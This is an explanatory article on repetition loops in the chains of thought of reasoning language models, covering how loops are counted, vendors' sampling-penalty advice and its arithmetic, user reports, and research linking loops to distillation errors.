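# Loops in the chain of thought of reasoning models and their traces in the activations

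## What a reasoning loop is and how loops are counted

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The text of that chain of thought is called the reasoning trace. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the words, word-pieces and digits that language models read and write. Sometimes the model stops making progress and repeats the same sentence, digits or idea, often until it has used up its token budget, the maximum length that the operator allows. This is a reasoning loop, which Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) calls a "doom loop". The user has to wait while the model repeats itself, pays for every token, and usually gets a wrong answer or none.

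### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. For every token so far, and at every layer of the network, it computes a vector of numbers called a hidden state. Attention is the step that carries information between positions: at each layer it assigns a weight to every token up to the current one, the weights add up to one, and the current hidden state takes in information from the other positions in those proportions. After the last layer, a linear map converts the newest hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

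$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the leading token rises to 87%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 51%. The model normally draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. In greedy decoding, which is what "temperature 0" means in practice, it always takes the most probable token. The model then appends the new token to the text and repeats the computation.

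The model's output becomes part of its input, so a sentence that appears three times in the trace affects what comes next. Repetition tends to make further repetition more probable, an effect known as self-reinforcement. Liquid AI points out that the model cannot leave such a loop at temperature 0, because it always picks the most probable token. At a higher temperature it can pick other tokens, but it rarely does once the repeated token's probability is close to 1.

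Research on loops also uses some tools and terms from elsewhere in the field. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from the hidden states, such as whether the model is repeating itself. A steering vector is a direction added to the hidden states during generation to change what the model writes. Distillation means training a student model, usually a smaller one, on text written by a stronger teacher model. Many of the models in the loop studies are distilled students.

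### Text degeneration before reasoning models

Language models produced repetitive text before reasoning models existed. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) brought wide attention to the problem, using "text degeneration" to mean the bland or repetitive text that results when a decoding method always favours likely words. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-2 Large continued the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens, and a continuation counted as repetitive if a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times at its end. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations were repetitive, against 0.28% of the human texts. Sampling from the full distribution lowered the rate to 0.22%, but the text was often incoherent. Better data later made the problem rarer. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) measured the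 share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, that share fell from 47.79% to 15.08% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition. Training on a more repetitive instruction set, built from Wikipedia text, raised it to 54.10%, so the low repetition in Alpaca, rather than instruction tuning as such, seems to have caused the improvement.

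Severe looping returned with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, again point to the training data, because chains of thought are full of backtracking and reflection, which revisit earlier steps by design.

### Four kinds of repetition

Some repetition in a reasoning trace is healthy, which makes loops harder to define than they were for GPT-2. The short traces below are invented and all involve the numbers 17 and 24.

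A numerical loop is verbatim repetition of digits, usually in a long calculation. A model with the task of giving 17 ÷ 24 to ten decimal places might write:

> 17 ÷ 24 = 0.70833333333333333333333333333333333333333…

and carry on until the budget runs out. Every digit here is correct, which is part of the difficulty: nothing in the digits themselves marks the point where the calculation became a loop. The repeating unit can also be a longer block of digits.

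In a statement loop the repeated unit is a sentence or a passage of reasoning:

> 17 × 24 is 408. Wait, let me check the multiplication. 17 × 24 is 408. Wait, let me check the multiplication. 17 × 24 is 408. Wait, …

The loop onset is the point where verbatim repetition begins in either kind of loop. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) named the two kinds in *Circular Reasoning* and built a benchmark, LoopBench, to provoke them.

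Semantic repetition is the same idea in different words, without progress:

> 17 × 24 is 408. Hmm, let me make sure. Seventeen lots of 24 come to 408. So the product should be 408. But is it really 408? Multiplying the two numbers gives 408, I think. …

No long string of words repeats, so a program that searches for exact copies finds none. A trace can also move from this state into a statement loop as its wording becomes more uniform.

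Useful re-checking goes back over a step and gets something out of it:

> 17 × 24 is 398. Let me check: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408. So 398 was wrong, and the product is 408.

A check that confirms a correct result is useful too, at least the first time. The last two kinds are hard to tell apart, since a fourth or fifth check looks much like the first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, distinguish them by what they contribute. Their "effective reflection" is a bounded series of corrections or reconsiderations that contributes to the solution and ends in a definite answer. "Excessive reflection" continues after useful progress has stopped and keeps returning to similar issues. They reserve "persistent looping" for identical content that does not end by itself within the budget. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses a narrower criterion,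 which suits a view of reasoning as search. It defines a loop as repeated resumption from a prefix (an opening stretch of the solution) that the model has already found to be wrong, even if no sentence is repeated.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave an early description of this behaviour, based on 400 annotated traces from DeepSeek-R1, the open-weights reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model typically restates the problem, works through to an interim answer, and then reconsiders that answer in one or more further cycles before it commits. Many of the later cycles go over a point that the model has already settled, which the paper calls rumination. In one trace, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. The model reaches the right answer, three, almost at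 once, and then goes back several times to what "half that much" refers to. In a harder problem, about seating eight people at a round table, the model found the correct count of 720 early on but then moved to 240 by another method. It was still comparing answers in its thirteenth cycle and had arrived at 480 by the twentieth.

Marjanović and colleagues allowed that moderate rumination may serve as self-verification rather than being a failure. They measured rumination partly by the share of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats, which rose with the difficulty of the mathematics problem. This share measures how repetitive a trace is, but there is no threshold above which the trace counts as a loop.

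### The counting rules

To report a loop rate, researchers do need a threshold, and they have put it in different places.

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appears in it at least 20 times. The copies need not be adjacent. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, which write shorter responses, they lower the threshold to 10 occurrences. The rule is deliberately strict. They tested it on responses from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, run at temperature 0 on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They found loops in 4% of the responses under this rule and in 49% under a looser one that required only ten repeats of a 10-gram. They read some of the responses that met only the looser rule, and nearly all were false positives, for example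 because the solution needed the same algebraic expression many times.

Small changes to the strict rule matter less, but they can still affect comparisons between models. Pipis and colleagues report that the order of the models stays the same, but their figures contain at least one exception. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loops more than the much smaller OpenThinker3-1.5B when the threshold is 20 repeats (37% against 30%), but less when it is 60 (22% against 27%). Both comparisons use the same models, problems and temperature.

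Liquid AI uses a far more sensitive rule, which counts a loop when a section of text repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters. Its purpose is also different. The company's engineers want to find the token where a loop starts so that they can retrain the model at that position, and they don't need twenty copies to do this.

Duan and colleagues use a separate rule for each kind of loop in LoopBench. A response contains a numerical loop if the length of the smallest repeating unit, in tokens, multiplied by the number of consecutive repeats, exceeds 500. They chose 500 because no problem in the benchmark calls for more than 500 digits, so a longer repeating string cannot be a legitimate answer. A response contains a statement loop if the smallest repeating unit, in whole sentences, recurs a minimum number of times, which they set by experience. The two rules give the numerical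 loop rate and the statement loop rate.

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) look for near-copies as well as exact ones. They split a trace into chunks at the blank lines and pass each chunk through an embedding model, a network that gives passages with similar content similar vectors. A chunk counts as "word salad" if its similarity to any earlier chunk is at least 0.99, where identical chunks score 1. When they label traces to train their detector, they compare a chunk only with the 100 before it. They also mark a "chopping point" at the start of the first unbroken run of such chunks and label everything after it as word salad, even chunks that fall below the threshold.

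Unlike these programs, human labellers can apply judgement. *Right On Q* (2026) instructs labellers to mark stretches where one unit repeats with at most trivial changes, either about eight times in a row or for about 1,000 characters. The instructions exclude reworded re-checking, "however unproductive", and any finite, purposeful list of cases.

An invented trace shows how far these rules can part company. The problem is to add up the first 240 decimals of 1/7. The model writes out the decimals, which are the block 142857 forty times over. It then writes the following paragraph six times, with a blank line after each copy:

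> Wait, the block 142857 has six digits, so 240 digits hold forty blocks. Let me check that again.

Finally it notes that each block sums to 27, multiplies by forty, answers 1,080 and stops. The answer is right.

| Rule | The 240 digits | The paragraph, six times |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues: a 30-gram at least 20 times | Loop, if each digit is one unit | No loop |
| Liquid AI: at least four repeats over at least 60 characters | Loop | Loop |
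| Duan and colleagues, numerical rule: more than 500 tokens | No loop | Not covered |
| Xie and colleagues: similarity of at least 0.99 to an earlier chunk | Not flagged, as a single chunk | Five of the six copies flagged |
| *Right On Q*: about eight repeats or 1,000 characters | Enough repeats, but arguably purposeful | No loop |
| Zhang and colleagues: identical content and no natural end | No loop | No loop |

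The first cell depends on whether the 30-gram is a run of tokens or a run of words. If it is a run of tokens and every digit is a separate token, the expansion contains 211 overlapping 30-grams. Because the block is six digits long, only six of these are distinct, and each occurs at least 35 times. If the 30-gram is a run of words, the whole expansion is a single word and there is no loop. Under the labels of Xie and colleagues, even the correct final answer would count as word salad, because it comes after the chopping point.

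Some of these verdicts would be reversed for a different trace. Suppose a model writes "Try n = 1, no solution. Try n = 2, no solution." and keeps counting up until its token budget runs out. Every run of 30 tokens contains a different set of numbers, so an exact 30-gram test finds no repeats, but the instructions in *Right On Q* classify an endless count as looping.

The studies also use different denominators. Pipis and colleagues report the share of responses that loop, Xie and colleagues report the share of chunks or tokens that are repeats, and *When Does In-Context Search Help?* reports the share of failed traces that loop. One very long looping trace among ten short, clean ones makes up about a tenth of the responses but may contain most of the tokens. Readers therefore can't infer much about which model loops more from a rate of 10% in one study and 40% in another, even if both studies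 used the same temperature and test problems. Comparing models within a single study is safer because the same counting rule applies to all of them.

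## Model makers' sampling advice, from QwQ-32B to Qwen3.8

Companies that release reasoning models usually mention loops in the model card, the documentation released with a model's weights. They recommend sampling settings to reduce loops but rarely explain why loops happen. The Qwen team has released several generations of open models since early 2025 and changed its recommendations between them, so its cards give the fullest history of this advice.

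### How the advice changed

In March 2025, Qwen told users of QwQ-32B to sample at temperature 0.6 instead of decoding greedily, "to avoid endless repetitions". It also recommended top-k sampling with k between 20 and 40, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling with p at 0.95, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the model still repeated itself, users could add a presence penalty between 0 and 2, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. Qwen warned that higher values may slightly worsen performance and occasionally make the model mix languages in its output.

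DeepSeek had given similar advice for R1 two months earlier, recommending a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text. Low temperatures can cause repetition and high ones incoherence, much as Holtzman and colleagues had found with GPT-2.

Qwen3, released in spring 2025, can answer with a reasoning trace ("thinking mode") or without one. For thinking mode, Qwen put the warning in capitals: "DO NOT use greedy decoding". Within weeks, Qwen added a tip near the top of the model card advising users who see "significant endless repetitions" to set the presence penalty to 1.5. For quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory, Qwen recommended a presence penalty of 1.5 in both modes from the start.

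For Qwen3.5, a series first released in February 2026, Qwen made a penalty of 1.5 the normal setting for general tasks and raised the temperature to 1.0. For "precise coding tasks" it kept the temperature at 0.6 and set the penalty to 0.

In the next generation, Qwen set the penalty to 0 for all thinking in Qwen3.6-27B but kept 1.5 for general thinking in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. In August 2026, Qwen again chose 0 for thinking mode in Qwen3.8-27B.

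| Model | Temperature when thinking | Presence penalty when thinking | Presence penalty without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (March 2025) | 0.6 | 0 to 2, as needed | No such mode |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6 | 1.5 if repetition is severe | 1.5 if repetition is severe |
| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 1.0, or 0.6 for precise coding | 1.5, or 0 for precise coding | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (April 2026) | 1.0, or 0.6 for precise coding | 1.5, or 0 for precise coding | 1.5 |
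| Qwen3.6-27B (April 2026) | 1.0, or 0.6 for precise coding | 0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The Qwen3.8 card still allows any penalty from 0 to 2 against endless repetition, with the same two warnings as in March 2025. So Qwen has changed the default but still treats loops as possible.

These numbers may not be finely tuned. For a time, the card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B recommended two penalties, 1.5 and 2.0, for reasoning tasks without thinking. A user pointed this out on Qwen's discussion page, and both parts of the card now give the same value. The cards contain no loop rates, with or without a penalty. Qwen does not explain why it changed the recommended penalty to 0 for some models, but the arithmetic of the penalties suggests some reasons.

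### How the penalties work

There are three common penalties. Let $u_i$ be the logit of token $i$, and $c_i$ the number of times that token has appeared so far. The presence penalty $\alpha$ and the frequency penalty $\beta$ are both subtractions:

$$u_i' = u_i - \alpha\,[c_i > 0] - \beta\,c_i$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 otherwise. Sampling software then applies the temperature $T$ and the softmax function to $u_i'$ instead of $u_i$.

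The presence penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or a thousand times, while the frequency penalty grows with every occurrence. *PresencePenalty*, a documentation page from the software vendor Aspose, describes values of 0.8 to 1.0 as a strong push towards new vocabulary, so Qwen's 1.5 is a high setting.

The third method, the repetition penalty, comes from Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *CTRL*. It divides instead of subtracting:

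$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big(u_i/(T\,\theta_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(u_j/(T\,\theta_j)\big)}$$

Here $\theta_i$ equals a constant $\theta$ if token $i$ has appeared and 1 if it has not. Keskar and colleagues found that a $\theta$ of about 1.2 worked well. The penalty lowers larger positive logits by more. At 1.2, a logit of 24 falls by 4 and a logit of 6 falls by 1. Dividing a negative logit by 1.2 would raise it, so common implementations multiply negative logits by $\theta$ instead. Qwen's model cards since Qwen3.5 set this penalty to 1.0, which switches it off.

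### A worked example

Suppose a model is stuck in a loop of 50 tokens. At each step, the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1, and none of the alternatives has appeared before. The odds in favour of the loop token are 999 to 1. A presence penalty of 1.5 divides these odds by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.48, which leaves 223 to 1. The probability of the loop token drops to about 0.9955.

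The change looks tiny, but it applies at each of the 50 tokens. Without the penalty, the chance of completing a pass without leaving the loop is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. With the penalty it is $0.9955^{50}$, or about 80%. The chance of leaving therefore rises from about 5% to 20% per pass, and the model stays in the loop for 224 tokens on average instead of 1,000. (It may of course fall back into the same loop later.)

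Self-reinforcement can cancel this gain, because each pass tends to make the loop token more probable while the presence penalty stays the same. If the probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the odds of the loop token grow tenfold, and the chance of leaving the loop is only about 2% per pass even with the penalty.

A frequency penalty also grows with each pass through the loop, so it would keep up. But it is largest for the tokens that any long text uses most often. At a penalty of 0.1, 300 commas lower the comma's logit by 30, which in practice bans further commas.

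#### Why the penalty does less in a long trace

The example assumed that none of the alternatives had appeared before, which is plausible a few hundred tokens into an answer. But after 20,000 tokens of mathematics, the model has already written nearly every sensible continuation, including "so", "but", "therefore", "let" and all ten digits. The presence penalty lowers the logits of these tokens and the loop token by the same 1.5 points, so the odds between them do not change.

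The next table repeats the calculation with the same loop and penalty, varying only the share of the alternatives' combined probability that belongs to unseen tokens.

| Share belonging to unseen tokens | Chance of leaving the loop per pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 6.5% |
| 0% | 5%, the same as without a penalty |

The marker that ends the reasoning trace is one useful token that remains unseen. The penalty makes this marker more likely relative to the tokens the model has already written, so the penalty may sometimes end a loop by ending the trace. Many of the other unseen tokens are rare words or words from other languages. Once a model has used the English "so", the penalty makes the Chinese equivalent 4.48 times as likely relative to "so" as it was before. This probably causes the language mixing, although Qwen does not give a mechanism.

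The penalty also does harm where repetition is correct. A program has to use the same name for a variable every time. If the model assigns 99% probability to the correct name, which it has used before, and 1% to a wrong name that it hasn't, a presence penalty of 1.5 raises the chance of an error at that token from 1% to 4.3%. A long program has hundreds of such tokens. That would be a good reason to set the penalty to 0 for precise coding.

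#### The effect of top-p and temperature

In the example so far, the model could draw any token in its vocabulary, but Qwen's recommended top-p setting of 0.95 discards all the alternatives whenever a single token has a probability of 0.95 or more. The loop token is above this limit both with the penalty (0.9955) and without it (0.999), so the chance of leaving the loop is zero in both cases.

The penalty can still help at the weaker points of a loop, such as the beginning of a sentence, where the next word is less certain. A penalty of 1.5 brings a token below the 0.95 limit if its probability was under about 0.988 to begin with. Take a token with a probability of 0.97 and a single unseen alternative. Without the penalty the model never leaves the loop at this token, but with it the chance is 12%. (This assumes that the software applies the penalty before the cut-off, as the widely used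 serving program vLLM does.)

Temperature can matter more than the penalty. In the earlier example of a 50-token loop without top-p, if the loop token has only one alternative, a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1 becomes 0.99999 at temperature 0.6. With no penalty, the chance of leaving the loop falls from 5% to 0.05% per pass. Adding a presence penalty of 1.5 at temperature 0.6 raises it only to 0.6%. By raising the temperature for general thinking from 0.6 to 1.0, Qwen may have reduced loops more than any penalty in its recommended range could. Pipis and colleagues measured fewer loops at higher temperatures, although the traces were still longer than necessary.

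This arithmetic fits the current advice fairly well. Answers without thinking are usually short, so many alternatives haven't appeared yet and the penalty can still favor them. In a long trace, the penalty has less effect on loops but still lowers accuracy. Qwen may also have trained its newer models to loop less. Neither reason explains why Qwen still recommends the penalty for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but dropped it for Qwen3.6-27B. The simplest guess is that Qwen tested the two models separately and found that one still needed it.

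Low temperatures have advantages when loops are not a problem. Liquid AI found that near-greedy decoding worked best once retraining had removed the loops, so loops seem to be part of the reason to use a higher temperature.

### Penalties and sampler order in practice

Users often run open models with software whose default settings differ from those on the model card. Ollama's *qwen3.6:27b*, a version packaged for home computers, has a presence penalty of 1.5 by default, although Qwen recommends 0 for this model in thinking mode.

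The order of the sampling steps can matter too. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, looked into complaints about endless output from QwQ-32B in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Many users had set a repetition penalty between 1.1 and 1.5. Unsloth reports in *QwQ-32B*, its guide to running the model, that this interfered with llama.cpp's sampling and did not work as expected. Its remedy was to apply top-k, top-p and temperature early and to move the "DRY" penalty, which had come first, after them. DRY penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that already occurs in the text.

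Unsloth tested this by asking the model to write a Flappy Bird game in Python, at temperature 0.6 with a repetition penalty of 1.1. The game ran with the new order, while llama.cpp's default order led to some looping and to code with errors such as an undefined variable. At a repetition penalty of 1.5, the output was no longer valid Python, and one line assigned a speed of "-" followed by a question mark. An uncompressed version of the model also failed with the default order, so compression was not the cause.

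The order could matter because a penalty applied before the top-k and top-p cut-offs can push the correct token out and let an unlikely one in, while a penalty applied after them can only reorder tokens that were already reasonable. But Unsloth's test is weak evidence for this. It used one prompt and one random seed, and neither order lists the repetition penalty, so it isn't clear which penalty caused the errors. Unsloth also found that turning the repetition penalty off worked. It at first advised against a strong DRY penalty because a value of 0.8 tended to cause syntax errors in code.

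### What users report

User reports give some idea of what still goes wrong, but not of how often. People with a problem are more likely to post, they rarely include the full trace, and they use "loop" for anything from exact repetition to slow progress.

Several reports about Qwen3.8-27B describe very long thinking. On Qwen's discussion page, one user wrote that the model spent 20,000 to more than 55,000 tokens on large coding prompts before it wrote any code, which took 45 to more than 80 minutes. The user described this as endless re-checking, which sounds more like semantic repetition than a statement loop. The long waits are partly due to the hardware, since these figures imply a speed of only about 7 to 11 tokens per second. The token counts are also within the 262,144 tokens that Qwen recommends in the model card for reasoning in agentic tasks.

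In another thread on Qwen's page, a user described asking the model whether a certain version of it supported a particular feature. The model answered correctly, but it used about 50 tool calls and 85,000 tokens, although the first five calls had been enough. Another user replied that the default reasoning effort is "xhigh", the highest of three levels, and should be lowered. Others answered that the model thought too much even at "low", and one said that simple tasks that had worked with Qwen3.6 now timed out.

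A third thread on Qwen's page attributes the overthinking to badly scaled weights in some of the later layers. The evidence is weak. The post's example is a trace of only 137 tokens, which several replies called normal, and other users disputed the analysis. One user ran the model for a day at the highest effort, with temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, and reported no looping in a stable set-up.

The problems users reported with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are closer to true loops. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user said the model repeated the same thought and then called the same tool with the same parameters, dozens of times. This happened in every vLLM version the user tried and in several compressed versions of the model. The developer allanchan339 (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on vLLM*, also saw reasoning loops more often than with Qwen3.5-27B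 in the same set-up, and attributed them to the model itself rather than to the template that formats its input. With the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, a user on Qwen's page found that phrases kept recurring in role-play even with the recommended presence penalty.

When sampling settings fail to prevent loops, an operator can still limit their length with a thinking budget, which Qwen's *Quickstart* describes for Qwen3. The software lets the model think up to a fixed number of tokens. If the trace is not finished by then, the software adds a sentence saying that time is limited and the model must answer now, closes the trace, and lets the model write its answer. This stops any kind of loop, but the answer then rests on whatever the model had worked out before the cut. Qwen advises a budget of more than 1,024 tokens. When the guide was written, only Alibaba's own cloud service had the feature built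 in, and users of open-source software had to program it themselves. The user with the 55,000-token traces had requested a budget of 2,048 tokens without effect, so the serving software may have ignored the request.

A reader commenting on the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) described training Qwen3-8B on reasoning traces that Qwen3-32B had written in another language. The new model often fell into repetition, although both original models rarely did. The reader knew about the presence penalty but wanted a remedy that reduced performance less. Sampling settings offered the same kind of remedy for all three models, so the difference must have come from the distillation, either from the traces themselves or from what the smaller model learned from them.

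## Why reasoning models loop according to Pipis and colleagues

A distilled student can loop often even when its teacher rarely does. Pipis and colleagues, from MIT and Microsoft Research, based their explanation of reasoning loops on this gap. They published the study in December 2025, presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and revised it in October 2026. They think a key cause of loops is "errors in learning", meaning differences between the probabilities in a model's training text and those the model learns. They measured loop rates in nine open models, then trained small transformers on a graph puzzle to find out how such errors could cause loops.

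### Loop rates on AIME problems

Pipis and colleagues tested the models on the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Each model generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. They kept each model's default top-k and top-p settings and used no repetition penalty. They counted loops by their strict rule, which requires the same 30-gram to appear at least 20 times in a response.

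| Model | Origin | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
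| QwQ-32B | Teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Distilled from OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, plus light reinforcement learning | 45% |

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less often as the temperature rose. In the OpenThinker3 family, loops largely disappeared at the higher temperatures, but the students still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

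The 20 responses at temperature 0 are not independent. Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, and small numerical differences between runs lead to only a few distinct traces. The rates in the table are therefore based on closer to 60 independent observations per model than 1,200. That is enough to distinguish 76% from 37%, but the two Phi-4 models are effectively tied.

Within the Qwen and OpenThinker3 families, smaller models loop more. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* reports the same pattern, though it counts returns to a rejected step as loops. Under greedy decoding, 83% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's failed traces on AIME 2025 contained such loops, compared with 52% for the 7B model and 44% for the 14B model. With top-p sampling, the shares were 48%, 38% and 28%. Duan and colleagues, however, found no significant correlation between model size and repetition on LoopBench.

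Most models also looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems of each exam by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then pooled the five easiest and the five hardest from all four exams. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Only the two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They would often find the answer, present it, and then repeat a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until the budget ran out. This happened more on easy problems because the models solved more of them.

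The results also hold outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the smaller Qwen and OpenThinker3 models again looped more than the larger ones, and the OpenThinker3 students looped far more than their teacher.

### What the gap between student and teacher implies

At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, loops in 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly, both models would assign the same probabilities to the next token after any given text, so at temperature 0 they would write the same traces and loop equally often. The difference must therefore come from places where the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's.

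This is a sound argument that errors in learning exist, but it is broad because it counts any difference between teacher and student as an error. The loop rates don't show which differences matter. The evidence is also narrower than the table suggests. DeepSeek-R1 is not among the nine models, so the measured gap between teacher and student comes only from QwQ-32B and its two students, both much smaller than their teacher.

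Size alone can't explain the rates, though. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loops in 37% of responses and QwQ-32B in 4%, even though they have the same number of parameters and started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to imitate R1's traces, while Qwen relied on reinforcement learning for QwQ-32B, which rewards a model for correct answers in its own traces. The difference in rates is consistent with the idea that imitation leaves errors behind, but the two companies also used different training data.

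The instruction-tuned models Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct barely loop, although their reasoning counterparts loop a lot. Pipis and colleagues suggest that errors in learning cause loops mainly when the training text contains many steps that lead backwards, as reasoning traces do.

### Handing a student's trace to its teacher

Pipis and colleagues examined two looping traces by OpenThinker3-1.5B in detail, both written with greedy decoding on problems from AIME 2025.

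In one problem, the letters A to L are randomly split into six pairs, each pair is put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The student correctly counts the possible pairings, then explains over and over, in slightly different words, that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. It escapes this semantic repetition, restates the problem several times, and turns to the pairs that contain G. There it returns to the fact about alphabetical order, and this time the wording settles into a statement loop that never ends. It needed to see that no two of the letters H to L can form a pair, because their word would come after any word containing G.

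The researchers cut the student's trace where the final loop begins and let the teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. In five greedy continuations, the teacher produced two distinct traces. One reached the right answer and the other missed a case, but neither looped. All five of the student's continuations from the same point looped.

The other problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The student correctly works out that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18. It then chooses a value for the last digit, which is in an even position, but still requires the other three even positions to add up to 18. This would make the last digit 0, which isn't available. The student reaches this contradiction and starts again, but repeats the mistake about five more times.

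In all five greedy continuations from the first contradiction, QwQ-32B found the mistake immediately and reached the correct answer. The student's new continuations repeated the same circular reasoning two or three more times before finding the mistake, and later got stuck while listing sets of three digits that add up to 17.

The original trace also ended in that later loop. The student had already found all three valid sets, but it kept checking 7 + 6 + 4 and 7 + 5 + 5 instead of counting the valid sets and moving on. When the researchers cut the trace there, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck as well.

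They also sampled 50 continuations per model at each cut, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each continuation made progress on the problem.

| Where the trace was cut | Student, temperature 0.7 | Teacher, temperature 0.7 | Student, temperature 1.0 | Teacher, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: start of the final loop | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
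| Digits: first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Digits: start of the final loop | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

The teacher is more likely than the student to make progress in every row, as we would expect if errors in learning cause loops. But we would expect the same of any stronger model, and the data come from only two traces, both from the smallest student.

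The teacher's loop is harder to explain by the student's training. The teacher, QwQ-32B, may have learning errors of its own. Pipis and colleagues also suggest that the student's muddled text may have affected it, since that text had already gone in circles several times before the cut. A larger test supports the idea that the prefix matters. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a training signal for each token. When they gave the teacher prefixes in which the student was already repeating itself, it continued the repetition in 93% of cases under greedy decoding.

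So a teacher model can often stop a student that is about to loop, but seldom one that is already looping. This is a problem for on-policy distillation, which relies on the teacher's signal to correct the student where it goes wrong. Yu and colleagues found that sixteen repetitions in the prefix reduced the measured divergence between the two models by a factor of 63, leaving almost no difference for training to correct. During training, the share of the student's responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

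### A hard step forward beside an easy step back

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors could cause loops. They call one "risk aversion", although it requires only a training objective that makes a model hedge. At some point in a trace, the teacher might usually take a step forward but sometimes return to an earlier point. The step back is easy to learn because it only repeats earlier text, while the right step forward is hard to pick out from several plausible ones.

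Their Proposition 3.1 treats an extreme case. There are $n$ kinds of situation, all equally common in the training data. In a situation of kind $i$, the data continue with the hard step $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and with the easy step $a_0$ with probability $p$. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. Its average training loss is

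$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is smallest when each one equals the coefficient in front of its logarithm:

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The easy step is correct equally often in every situation, so it keeps its full probability. The hard steps have to share what remains.

If the teacher steps back with probability $p = 0.3$, it moves forward 70% of the time. With five indistinguishable forward options, each gets a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for stepping back, so greedy decoding steps back. With two options, each gets 0.35 and greedy decoding moves forward, though it may pick the wrong one. Greedy decoding steps back once the number of options $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, which is 2.33 here, so three options are enough. If the teacher stepped back only 10% of the time, it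 would take ten.

If the step back returns the model to much the same situation, it makes the same choice again and so loops. The teacher never loops this way under greedy decoding, because its most probable step is always the correct one.

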